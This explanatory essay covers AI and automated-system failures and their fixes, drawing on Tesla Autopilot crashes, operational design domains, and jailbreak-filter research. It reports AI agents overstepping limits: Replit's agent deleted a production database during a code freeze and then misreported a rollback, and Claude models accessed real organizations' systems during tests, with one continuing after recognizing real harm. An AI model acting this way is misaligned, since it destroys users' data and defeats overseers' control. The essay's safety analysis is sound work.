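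The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests, moved some evaluations offline and began modifying its training, but conceded that training alone is not yet enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

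According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it could also have avoided some failures by stating the permitted targets and actions, but says ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. That ambiguity is the best reason to take the incidents seriously, because a customer who asks an agent to collect some data is unlikely to list everything it must not do.

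### Telling the causes apart

An agent can act against its user's wishes because an instruction has dropped out of its input, because it misjudges the situation, or because it does not follow an instruction it has understood. These causes have different remedies. A permanent memory file might have saved Yue's email, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database if the order to freeze was already in the agent's input.

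Developers can investigate the cause by looking at exactly what the model received just before the harmful action, then rerunning that moment many times with one thing changed. If restoring a missing instruction stops the deletions, its absence was probably the cause. If the deletions happen just as often with the instruction in place and the situation spelled out, neither the missing instruction nor confusion about the situation is a good explanation.

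Nobody has published such a test for Yue's inbox or Lemkin's database. Replit's agent seems to have had its instructions when it deleted the database. It later wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes it as writing "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". But the agent wrote these statements after the deletion, when Lemkin's complaints may have put the instructions back into its input. Tom's Hardware reported that it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the episode 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. A language model asked to explain itself will write something plausible whether or not it is true, and this one had already been wrong about the rollback. The agent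 may well have ignored an instruction it had, but a log of its input at the time of the deletion would be much better evidence than what it wrote afterward.

The false murder tip looks more like a misjudged situation. No instruction clearly forbade using the form and nothing was blocking the model, so "persistence" does not describe it. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The workarounds are closer to disregarding a restriction, although the restriction often came from a website or the model's tools rather than from its user.

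*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

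Confusion about whether the systems were simulated is probably only part of the explanation for these incidents. When researchers edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but kept attacking them. At least in that transcript, understanding the situation better did not stop it, which gives reason to doubt that more capable agents will avoid such failures just because they misjudge less.

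Anthropic argued in September that this behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The workarounds it disclosed a month later were much less severe, but they arose in ordinary tasks, such as a statistics project.

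## Operational design domains as limits on permitted inputs

Replit limited what its coding agent could do by cutting it off from live databases. Developers can also limit the inputs that reach a system. In automated driving, they do this with an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed for. If developers test the system well within its domain and keep it from running anywhere else, many untested inputs never reach it.

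### Writing a domain as a list of conditions

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, the SAE standard that also sets out the levels of driving automation. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, repeats it. The domain's conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

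The international standard ISO 34503 sets out how to specify a domain. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it arranges static and dynamic attributes in a hierarchy and applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, at which the system does the driving within its domain. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its domain has no limits. Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* describes a 2020 industry guide that also gives measurement ranges for some terms. The ranges are useful because two companies could mean different things by "light rain".

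Suppose a company is writing the domain for a highway driving system. It might require all of these conditions:

- The road is a divided highway that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps.
- The system can detect the markings on both sides of its lane.
- The car is going no faster than 75 mph.
- The driver could see at least 500 feet ahead in daylight, so fog and heavy rain are out.
- There is no construction zone.

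The distance has a physical basis, since a car at 75 mph needs about 430 feet to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard. A scene is inside the domain only if it meets every condition.

| Scene | Condition that fails | Inside the domain? |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway on a dry afternoon, at 65 mph | None | Yes |
| The same freeway in fog, with 200 feet of visibility | Visibility | No |
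| The Delray Beach highway in clear weather, at 69 mph | Type of road, because of its driveways | No |
| A freeway at 4 a.m. in clear weather, at 70 mph, with a fire truck parked across the lane | None | Yes |

The fire truck scene resembles a real crash in February 2023, when a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire truck blocking a lane of Interstate 680 in California, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit in 2026 (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

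Adding "no stationary vehicle in the lane" to the company's list would achieve very little. The car would have to detect the vehicle to determine that it had left its domain, and a car that could do that reliably and early enough could simply brake.

### Declaring, detecting and enforcing

A vehicle can leave its permitted conditions even when the manual lists them. Under guidance from the University of York, a maker should show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing control to a driver or stopping. The maker may have to narrow the conditions if it can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within them.

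The simplest way to detect a boundary is to compare the car's position with a map of approved roads. A *geofence* then prevents the system from running anywhere else. This works well for limits based on road type, which rarely changes, but a map can be wrong or out of date. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closed ramps into freeway construction zones, on roads they could normally use. Where a service road runs beside a freeway, a small positioning error can also cause the system to mistake one for the other.

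Fog and faded lane markings change too quickly for a map, so the car has to check for them with its sensors. But a weakness in the sensors can affect both the driving and the check. A camera that fails to recognize a crossing truck will also fail to detect that the road has cross traffic. The check can also come too late, since a car that detects a fog bank by driving into it has already left its domain.

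Once the car has detected the change, it must either hand control to a driver or stop safely. A handover takes time, and a car at 75 mph travels 1,100 feet in ten seconds, possibly all of it outside the domain. A handover also requires the driver to be paying attention, which the Tesla crashes suggest is a poor assumption. A safe stop needs no driver, but it does need a safe place to stop. Waymo's cars blocked intersections during the San Francisco blackout, and Cruise's car dragged a woman while moving to a better place to stop.

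### The dispute over Autopilot's limits

Tesla's owner's manual listed conditions for Autopilot that closely resemble an operational design domain. It called for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and advised against using Autopilot on city streets, on winding roads with sharp curves, and in weather with poor visibility. The NTSB pointed out that the software required adequate lane markings but did not check the type of road, so drivers could use Autopilot on highways like the one in Delray Beach.

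The NTSB had identified this gap after the 2016 crash in Williston and made two recommendations. In H-17-41, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In H-17-38, it asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so. By January 2020, the NTSB had rated the other five carmakers' responses acceptable but was still waiting for an official response from Tesla.

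NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method", but would use its authority if it found a trend of defects or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The NTSB rated this reply unacceptable, and later listed NHTSA's inaction among the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash. NHTSA's approach is weak because a trend of defects usually becomes visible only after a number of crashes. It also suits Autopilot poorly, because Autopilot was performing as designed when it let drivers use it on unsuitable roads. In NHTSA's defense, domain limits would have prevented only some of Autopilot's crashes, and none of the 16 at emergency and road-maintenance scenes.

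Tesla answered that domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use such systems. It told the NTSB that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

J3016 gives this argument some support. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* explains that the levels depend on the role a design expects the driver to play, not necessarily on what the driver does. At Level 2, that role includes deciding when to use the system. But the definition of an operational design domain covers any driving automation system, and Tesla had published conditions for this system. By 2025, Tesla was making a milder argument in court, that the definition was accurate but incomplete because it left out the driver's choice.

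Tesla may well be right about who is responsible under the standard, but that doesn't settle whether it should have restricted Autopilot, because drivers may not do the task they are assigned. A restriction was also feasible, because Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on, as the NTSB noted in its Delray Beach report.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury considered the question in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, less than two months after the one in Delray Beach. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane rural road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. The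 SUV struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

Tesla's software did enforce some limits on that road. Away from highways and limited-access roads, the cruise control held the car to 45 mph, so it must have had some way of telling the types of road apart. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and was going 62 mph. (In Delray Beach, Autopilot had accepted a speed of 69 mph on a road with driveways, so either that car had no such limit or its software counted the road as a highway.)

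Tesla also penalized inattentive drivers with "strikeouts". McGee had collected 23 in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Because drivers could clear a strikeout this way in a few seconds, it barely restricted their use of Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* lists two of the plaintiffs' main theories: that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to its operational design domain, and that it monitored drivers poorly.

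Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to reverse the verdict. The appeal was still pending in the summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, filed a brief supporting Tesla with three other trade groups. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and that in 2019 geofencing was not customary and ordinary buyers would not have expected it. The brief may be right about custom, but the NTSB had asked for such limits in 2017 and this car already applied a speed limit by type of road,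 so it is hard to argue that the technology was unavailable.

Tesla has a better argument about causation. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that keeping Autopilot within its domain would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been looking for his phone anyway. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought he had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, but had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A geofence would more plausibly have helped in Delray Beach, where the driver seems to have relied on Autosteer almost as soon as he switched it on.

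### Conditions and events

Even a perfectly enforced domain would not have excluded the fire truck on Interstate 680. A domain consists of conditions, such as the type of road or the amount of rain, which usually last long enough for a car to check them. Events such as a truck pulling out or the car ahead swerving away can happen while all of those conditions are met.

The Cruise crash could also have happened inside an operational design domain, since any ordinary trip in San Francisco involves traffic lights, crosswalks and pedestrians. Cruise could hardly have excluded people landing in front of the car from the domain, because the car could detect this only after it had happened.

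Domains are still useful for planning tests. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* notes that the domain determines the types of scenario a vehicle may encounter. With six attributes and four possible values for each, there are 4,096 combinations of conditions, and a simulator could run through all of them. But any number of events could occur under each combination. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every driving situation, and calls for testing all the essential scenarios in the original design. A team still has to decide which scenarios are essential, and could easily leave out a pedestrian trapped under a stopped car.

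*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building an operational design domain from data using kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. This could catch odd combinations of conditions that an expert would not think to list. It seems less likely to help with sudden events, since a scene can look familiar until a second before a crash.

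### Domains for chatbots and agents

Microsoft's cap of five turns per Bing Chat session worked much like a domain limit. The software could count turns exactly and end the session, but long conversations were only part of the problem, since Bing Chat could also produce hostile replies in very short ones.

A month after Bing Chat's launch, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its risks to be assessed without one. Similarly, aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. The proposed categories for defining a domain are the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets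 such as data and money.

This is a sensible way to look for hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data underrepresented them. But most of the categories are hard to use as limits on a running chatbot. A car can measure visibility, but a chatbot usually can't determine a user's age or state of health from a typed message.

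Open text also has no agreed list of attributes. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) criticizes the ad hoc categories researchers use to describe what their agents can do, and suggests a standard hierarchy that runs, for example, from web use to travel to ticket booking. This would make agents easier to compare, but it classifies tasks rather than inputs. A working payment page and a broken one would therefore both count as ticket booking, although an agent might handle only the working one properly.

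Developers often try to limit a chatbot's topics by instructing it on what it may discuss. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 20 open-weight models the instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as booking medical appointments, and then asking questions outside those roles. On average, the models failed to refuse 12 percent of plainly off-topic questions and 71 percent when the questions were disguised to look relevant. In one example, the appointment assistant refused to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but did so when the request mentioned a compliance audit and a customer's "mixed-number transaction".

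Results varied widely even between similar models. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused 93 percent of the disguised questions in English, while a 32-billion-parameter version refused 4 percent. The stricter model also refused 18 percent of legitimate questions. Repeating the instructions helped some models considerably. Lei and colleagues treat answering a harmless off-topic question as a sign that other restrictions could fail too. That is plausible, but a model might follow a restriction on dangerous requests more reliably than one on questions about fractions.

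A separate program could check the topic instead, but it would make mistakes too. Suppose a company excludes conversations about suicide from its chatbot's domain, and 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. If the company's detector catches 95 percent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, then out of a million messages it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag about 10,000. An age limit has the same problem if the company has to guess users' ages from what they write.

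Limits on tools are easier to enforce, because a program can block an action regardless of what the model writes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) proposes "symbolic guardrails" for agents with a narrow range of tasks. The paper classes OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A booking agent might need only four tools, and a developer could write strict rules for each. Writing rules for every command OpenClaw could run would be much harder.

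Blocking individual actions can also fail to prevent a harmful sequence of them. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email, for example, might leak the records by emailing them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this gap and adds that the rules may be wrong and that developers may verify an agent's plan against an inaccurate model of its surroundings. It cites a safety benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 percent.

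*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes instead that developers identify the technical, legal and institutional constraints in a field and supply them to the AI system in a suitable form. This might have prevented Claude's false murder tip. But constraints that are only text in the model's input can fail in the same ways as Yue's instruction to wait and Lemkin's code freeze.

The EU's AI Act relies on a looser idea, a system's "intended purpose". This is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider specifies in its advertising as well as in the manual. Counting advertising would have made it harder for Tesla to rely on its manual, because one of its commercials had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers other uses that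 could result from predictable human behavior. The idea of an intended purpose does less to limit a general-purpose chatbot, because that purpose can include almost anything a user might type.

Chatbots and agents also need a safe way to stop when they leave their domain. A chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide could leave that person alone at a dangerous moment. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the records split between the old location and the new one. For the database, at least, a well-known precaution is to have the agent work on a copy and replace the original only after the whole job succeeds.

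## Fixes that block the triggering input and leave the failure class

Limits on inputs and tools never keep out every untested case, so makers also have to repair systems after they fail. A *narrow patch* blocks the triggering input and leaves most of the failure class untouched. A *broad fix* makes the system respond properly to most of the class, including untried inputs. Suppose a shopping chatbot recommends a child's car seat that the manufacturer has recalled. The chatbot's maker could block questions about that seat within minutes. Having the chatbot check every product against the official recall list would take longer to set up, but it would also cover seats that manufacturers recall later.

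### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labels pictures so that users can search for a dog or a beach. A couple of months after the release, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label. An executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

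Two former Google employees later blamed the training images, which included too few photos of Black people, and said Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). If they are right, the failure class was all photos of dark-skinned people that the software misclassified, whatever label it applied. Removing the "gorilla" label prevented one especially insulting result, but the software could still misclassify the photos.

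Other Google products made related mistakes. Years later, a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and Google fixed the problem before users had access to it. In 2020, a Google image-labeling service labeled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. These mistakes suggest that the cause of the Photos problem went well beyond one label, although they don't show that Photos still had the problem, because they occurred in separate products.

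In 2018, Wired found that Google Lens, a newer tool for searching the web with a photo, could not identify a gorilla either. The New York Times tested Photos again in 2023 with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the images included all of them. Apple's app had almost the same gap. When the reporters gave Lens a picture of a gorilla, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas, so Google's software could probably recognize gorillas by then. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labeling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

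Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". That seems right, since few people need to search for gorillas and the insult was serious. After eight years, the block is harder to defend as a repair. Google said it had diversified its image collections, but users can't check whether the promised repair worked while the block remains.

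### AI Overviews, from glue to invented proverbs

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A language model writes them from web pages the search engine finds. In May 2024, Google announced it was bringing them to everyone in the United States, and users soon found absurd ones. Fortune (2024) quoted an overview about pizza that advised people to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently because of a satirical article from The Onion.

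Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, its blog post about the episode, that before the launch it had tried to provoke bad answers, run samples of typical queries and tested the feature on a share of live searches. It said that "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, which Google calls a "data void", and a geological software company had republished the satire on its website. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake.

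The data void explains the advice to eat rocks better than the advice to put glue on pizza. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* pointed out that asking how to get cheese to stick to pizza is a straightforward use of Google, and that the older search engine handled it fine. Sound advice about pizza is plentiful, so the failure there was taking a joke seriously instead of using better sources.

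Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and users' posts as sources, and showed overviews less often where they had not been helpful. It wrote that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one", and these changes look like broad fixes. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it is weak evidence of how often answers were merely wrong.

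Eleven months later, users noticed that they could type an invented saying followed by the word "meaning" and get an explanation of it. Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", and the overview explained it as a real saying. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports that the same thing happened with "you can't lick a badger twice", on a results page that also showed no matches for the phrase. Google again mentioned data voids and nonsensical searches in its reply. By Google's own account, then, these failures belonged to the same class as the rocks answer, and the 2024 changes had missed a good part of that class. The changes may still have made such answers rarer, but Google published no rates from before and after.

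A fix Google made in January 2026 looked more like a narrow patch. The Guardian had reported that an AI overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google then removed the overviews for two wordings of the question. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced one. According to Storyboard18, checks several hours after the Guardian published its report on the removals found no overviews for the reworded queries either. Google said that its clinicians had found much of the criticized information accurate, and that it works on "broad improvements" as well as removals. However, because the overviews for the reworded queries disappeared only after a newspaper had listed the wordings, their removal is poor evidence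 of a broad improvement.

The startup Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the Times by running 4,326 searches on factual questions with known answers. The overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). But only 39 percent of the later overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent, while the share of answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. Google objected that the questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches.

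*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that about 11 percent of 98,020 claims did not match the cited pages, compared with a third of claims in Oumi's study. Oumi used harder questions and checked claims only against the passages the overviews linked to, which probably explains much of the difference.

Google has also defended the overviews as about as accurate as its featured snippets, the short extracts it has long shown above search results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. When both features appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33 percent of cases, so Google's comparison is not very reassuring on that subject.

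None of these studies shows whether the 2024 changes worked. Oumi's questions all have real answers, so none are about made-up proverbs or other false premises. A system could get much better at answering Oumi's questions without getting better at declining to answer.

### The arithmetic of rare kinds

Suppose a service is used a million times a day, and 1,000 kinds of input each cause a failure once in a million uses. The service would fail 1,000 times a day. If the maker fixed the failures caused by ten of those kinds, the service would still fail 990 times a day.

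The maker could patch every kind of failure it sees. Each kind has a 63 percent chance (1 − e^(−1)) of appearing in a million uses, so patching all those that appeared would remove about 63 percent of failures. If the same overall failure rate came instead from a million kinds, each causing a failure once in a billion uses, the maker would again see about 1,000 failures, nearly all of different kinds. Patching all of them would remove only 0.1 percent of failures.

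Koopman described this problem for driverless cars in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If surprises on the road have a "heavy tail", with a great many rare kinds that together pose a substantial risk, a company that drives its cars and fixes each problem after it causes a failure may never make them safe enough.

A maker can estimate the chance that its next failure will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that this chance is roughly the share of observed failures that are the only one of their kind. That share would be about 37 percent with the thousand kinds and 99.9 percent with the million.

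Real failures are rarely spread so evenly. If ten kinds cause half of all failures, patching those ten halves the failure rate. Fixing problems one at a time therefore works well at first, but each patch helps less as the common kinds disappear. A broad fix helps because it covers many kinds at once, including some that have never appeared.

### What narrow patches are good for

Narrow patches are quick to make. Google could remove a label much sooner than it could collect new photos and retrain its software, and Microsoft capped Bing Chat's conversations ten days after launch. Narrow patches are also easy to test and undo. Anyone can confirm that a search for gorillas returns nothing, and Microsoft began loosening its cap after four days. Broad changes are riskier because they affect inputs the system already handled well. Waymo blamed its cars' school-bus violations on such a change.

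A quick patch limits the harm while engineers work on the cause, provided they keep working on it. It is less useful when one failure can do grave damage before anyone responds. For example, a patch after the Cruise crash could protect other pedestrians, but the car had already dragged a woman.

Blocking can also stop many harmless messages, particularly when a filter reacts to the form of a message instead of its meaning. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety filter at the Shenzhen company Sangfor caught 97 percent of harmful messages involving role-play but also blocked 67 percent of the harmless ones. A test that contained only harmful messages would not have revealed this problem.

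### How to tell how far a fix reaches

Repeating the triggering input after a fix is a necessary test, but a narrow patch passes it too. Three further checks can distinguish a narrow patch from a broad fix.

To test whether a fix covers more than the triggering input, someone who did not work on it writes new inputs that should fail for the same reason. The engineers don't see these inputs until the fix is finished, because otherwise the fix may work only on the test. Anthropic found in 2026 that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests lowered the failure rate on that test, but not on separate automated audits. It warned that such training can make the remaining problem harder to detect.

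Testers change the triggering input slightly to see whether the failure recurs, as the reporters did with the liver-test queries. They should also try similar but harmless inputs, such as pictures of gorillas in Google Photos, to measure how often the fix blocks them.

To measure whether a fix lowered the failure rate, testers need to give the old and new versions the same inputs, since publicity alone can change what people type. They also need very large samples to detect a change in rare failures. If a fix cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, testers need about 47,000 trials of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it cuts the rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, they need about 47 million trials of each. Testers can instead use deliberately difficult inputs, as OpenAI did for mental health,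 but they then learn little about failure rates in everyday use.

### Learning from a handful of failures

Researchers have applied these checks to filters that block jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer could get from a single example of each kind of jailbreak. They had a language model generate up to 1,000 similar examples per kind, then used these and ordinary harmless queries to train a filter that screens messages before they reach the main model.

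The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240 on new examples of the same kinds, and by more than 15 on variants it had not seen. The smaller figure, still a large improvement, better shows how far the fix reached. Filters that matched patterns in the text did well on the original kinds but lost much more of their effect on the variants. Most of the trained filter's benefit came from the generated examples. Without them, about 12 percent of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent with all of them.

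The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, although the researchers measured this on the same collection of conversations that supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues also cautioned that attackers who know about the defense might design attacks to evade it, and that responding quickly suits failures that each do little harm.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested whether one filter could keep learning. The developers updated the filter on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn without resetting it, and it blocked an average of 98 percent.

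Sangfor has used this approach on a commercial product since April 2026. For each new kind of failure, staff confirm the problem and collect about 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new kinds of failure. The exception involved languages with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

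Ming and colleagues tested six of these fixes on real traffic kept out of training. For messages seeking help with gambling, the filter went from catching 43 percent of harmful messages to 99 percent, and from blocking 18 percent of harmless ones to 1.5 percent. The harmless training examples for this fix were also about gambling, so the filter could not succeed by blocking the whole subject. On three sets of jailbreaks reproduced from other researchers' work, the filter's scores rose from 75 to 94, from 82 to 97 and from 71 to 92, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed threats and false alarms.

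In one of their experiments, fixing only what went wrong produced a weaker filter. When they trained it only on examples that the old version had classified wrongly or with low confidence, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than when they added some that the old version had handled well. In the gambling case, it also blocked nearly six times as many harmless messages.

Each fix still helped only a little with other kinds of failure. The filter scored 58 on the sixth kind at the start and only 69 after the five earlier rounds of training. Training on the sixth kind then raised the score to 97. Each fix covered most of one failure class, which is much more than a single input, but Sangfor's filter still needs a separate fix for each rare kind. Someone also has to notice each failure. In the same tests, the automatic detector in *AdaptiveGuard* never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because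 the messages looked ordinary. Sangfor's system handles only single exchanges, so it would not address the failures that Bing Chat and ChatGPT showed in long conversations.

Training can sometimes improve behavior on inputs it didn't cover. Anthropic reported that training its Claude models on documents about the principles it wants them to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved their behavior in situations very different from the training material. In other work, Anthropic found that after an added stage of training, examples from simple one-reply conversations could improve a model's behavior as an email agent.

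### The earlier fixes, sorted

For most of the earlier cases, the makers published too little for all three checks, so the judgments below are provisional. The fixes that seem to prevent the widest range of failures, such as Replit's separate databases, mostly work without recognizing the triggering input.

| Case | Fix | Apparent reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Five-turn cap | Narrow, since a single question could also produce a threat |
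| Grok | Deleting the stray instructions | Unclear, since xAI described replaying only the posts that had caused trouble |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Restoring the old model, then training GPT-5 against sycophancy | Fairly broad, with a drop of 69 to 75 percent in live traffic |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Further training and new tests | Probably broad, though OpenAI designed the tests itself |
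| Tesla Autopilot | Recall 23V838 | Narrow, since it did not improve the detection of trucks or stopped vehicles |
| Cruise | Keeping the car still after such a collision | Probably broad, since it applies however the person got under the car |
| Waymo and school buses | November 2025 update | Incomplete, since violations continued |
| Waymo in the blackout | Alerts for surges in requests and a way to mark blacked-out regions | Probably broad for power failures, unknown for other emergencies |
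| Replit | Separate development and production databases | Broad for this kind of data loss |
| Summer Yue's inbox | A rule in the agent's memory file | Narrow, since it protects one instruction for one user |
| Claude on real websites | No live internet access during internal evaluations | Broad within those evaluations, but no protection for customers |

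## Whether the input shifts were foreseeable

Many of these fixes took only days once the makers knew what had gone wrong. People who ask whether the makers could have known sooner often conflate three questions: whether anyone could have predicted the exact event, whether the maker could have listed the class of failure, and whether somebody already knew about the problem.

Whether a crash was foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have predicted that a Nissan would throw a woman in front of a Cruise car at Fifth and Market on October 2, 2023, but an engineer could have listed "a person is under the car after a collision" as a possible situation years earlier. There is no public evidence that anyone at Cruise did so.

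A failure is *foreseeable* if a competent team could have listed its class before release using what people knew at the time, whether or not anyone did. The team need not have predicted the exact event, because a good test of the class would cover it. Companies that call an incident unprecedented and critics who call it obvious can both be right, because the companies usually mean the exact event and the critics usually mean the class.

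### Hindsight bias

Knowing what happened makes it hard to judge what a developer should have expected. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) measured this effect in three experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence presenting one outcome as the true one. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

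In one of Fischhoff's 24 comparisons, students who had not read an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Naming an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after defeats.

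In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. These students were in roughly the same position as a critic who judges a developer after a failure.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replication studies, lists two failed replications and one successful one. The successful study, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people.

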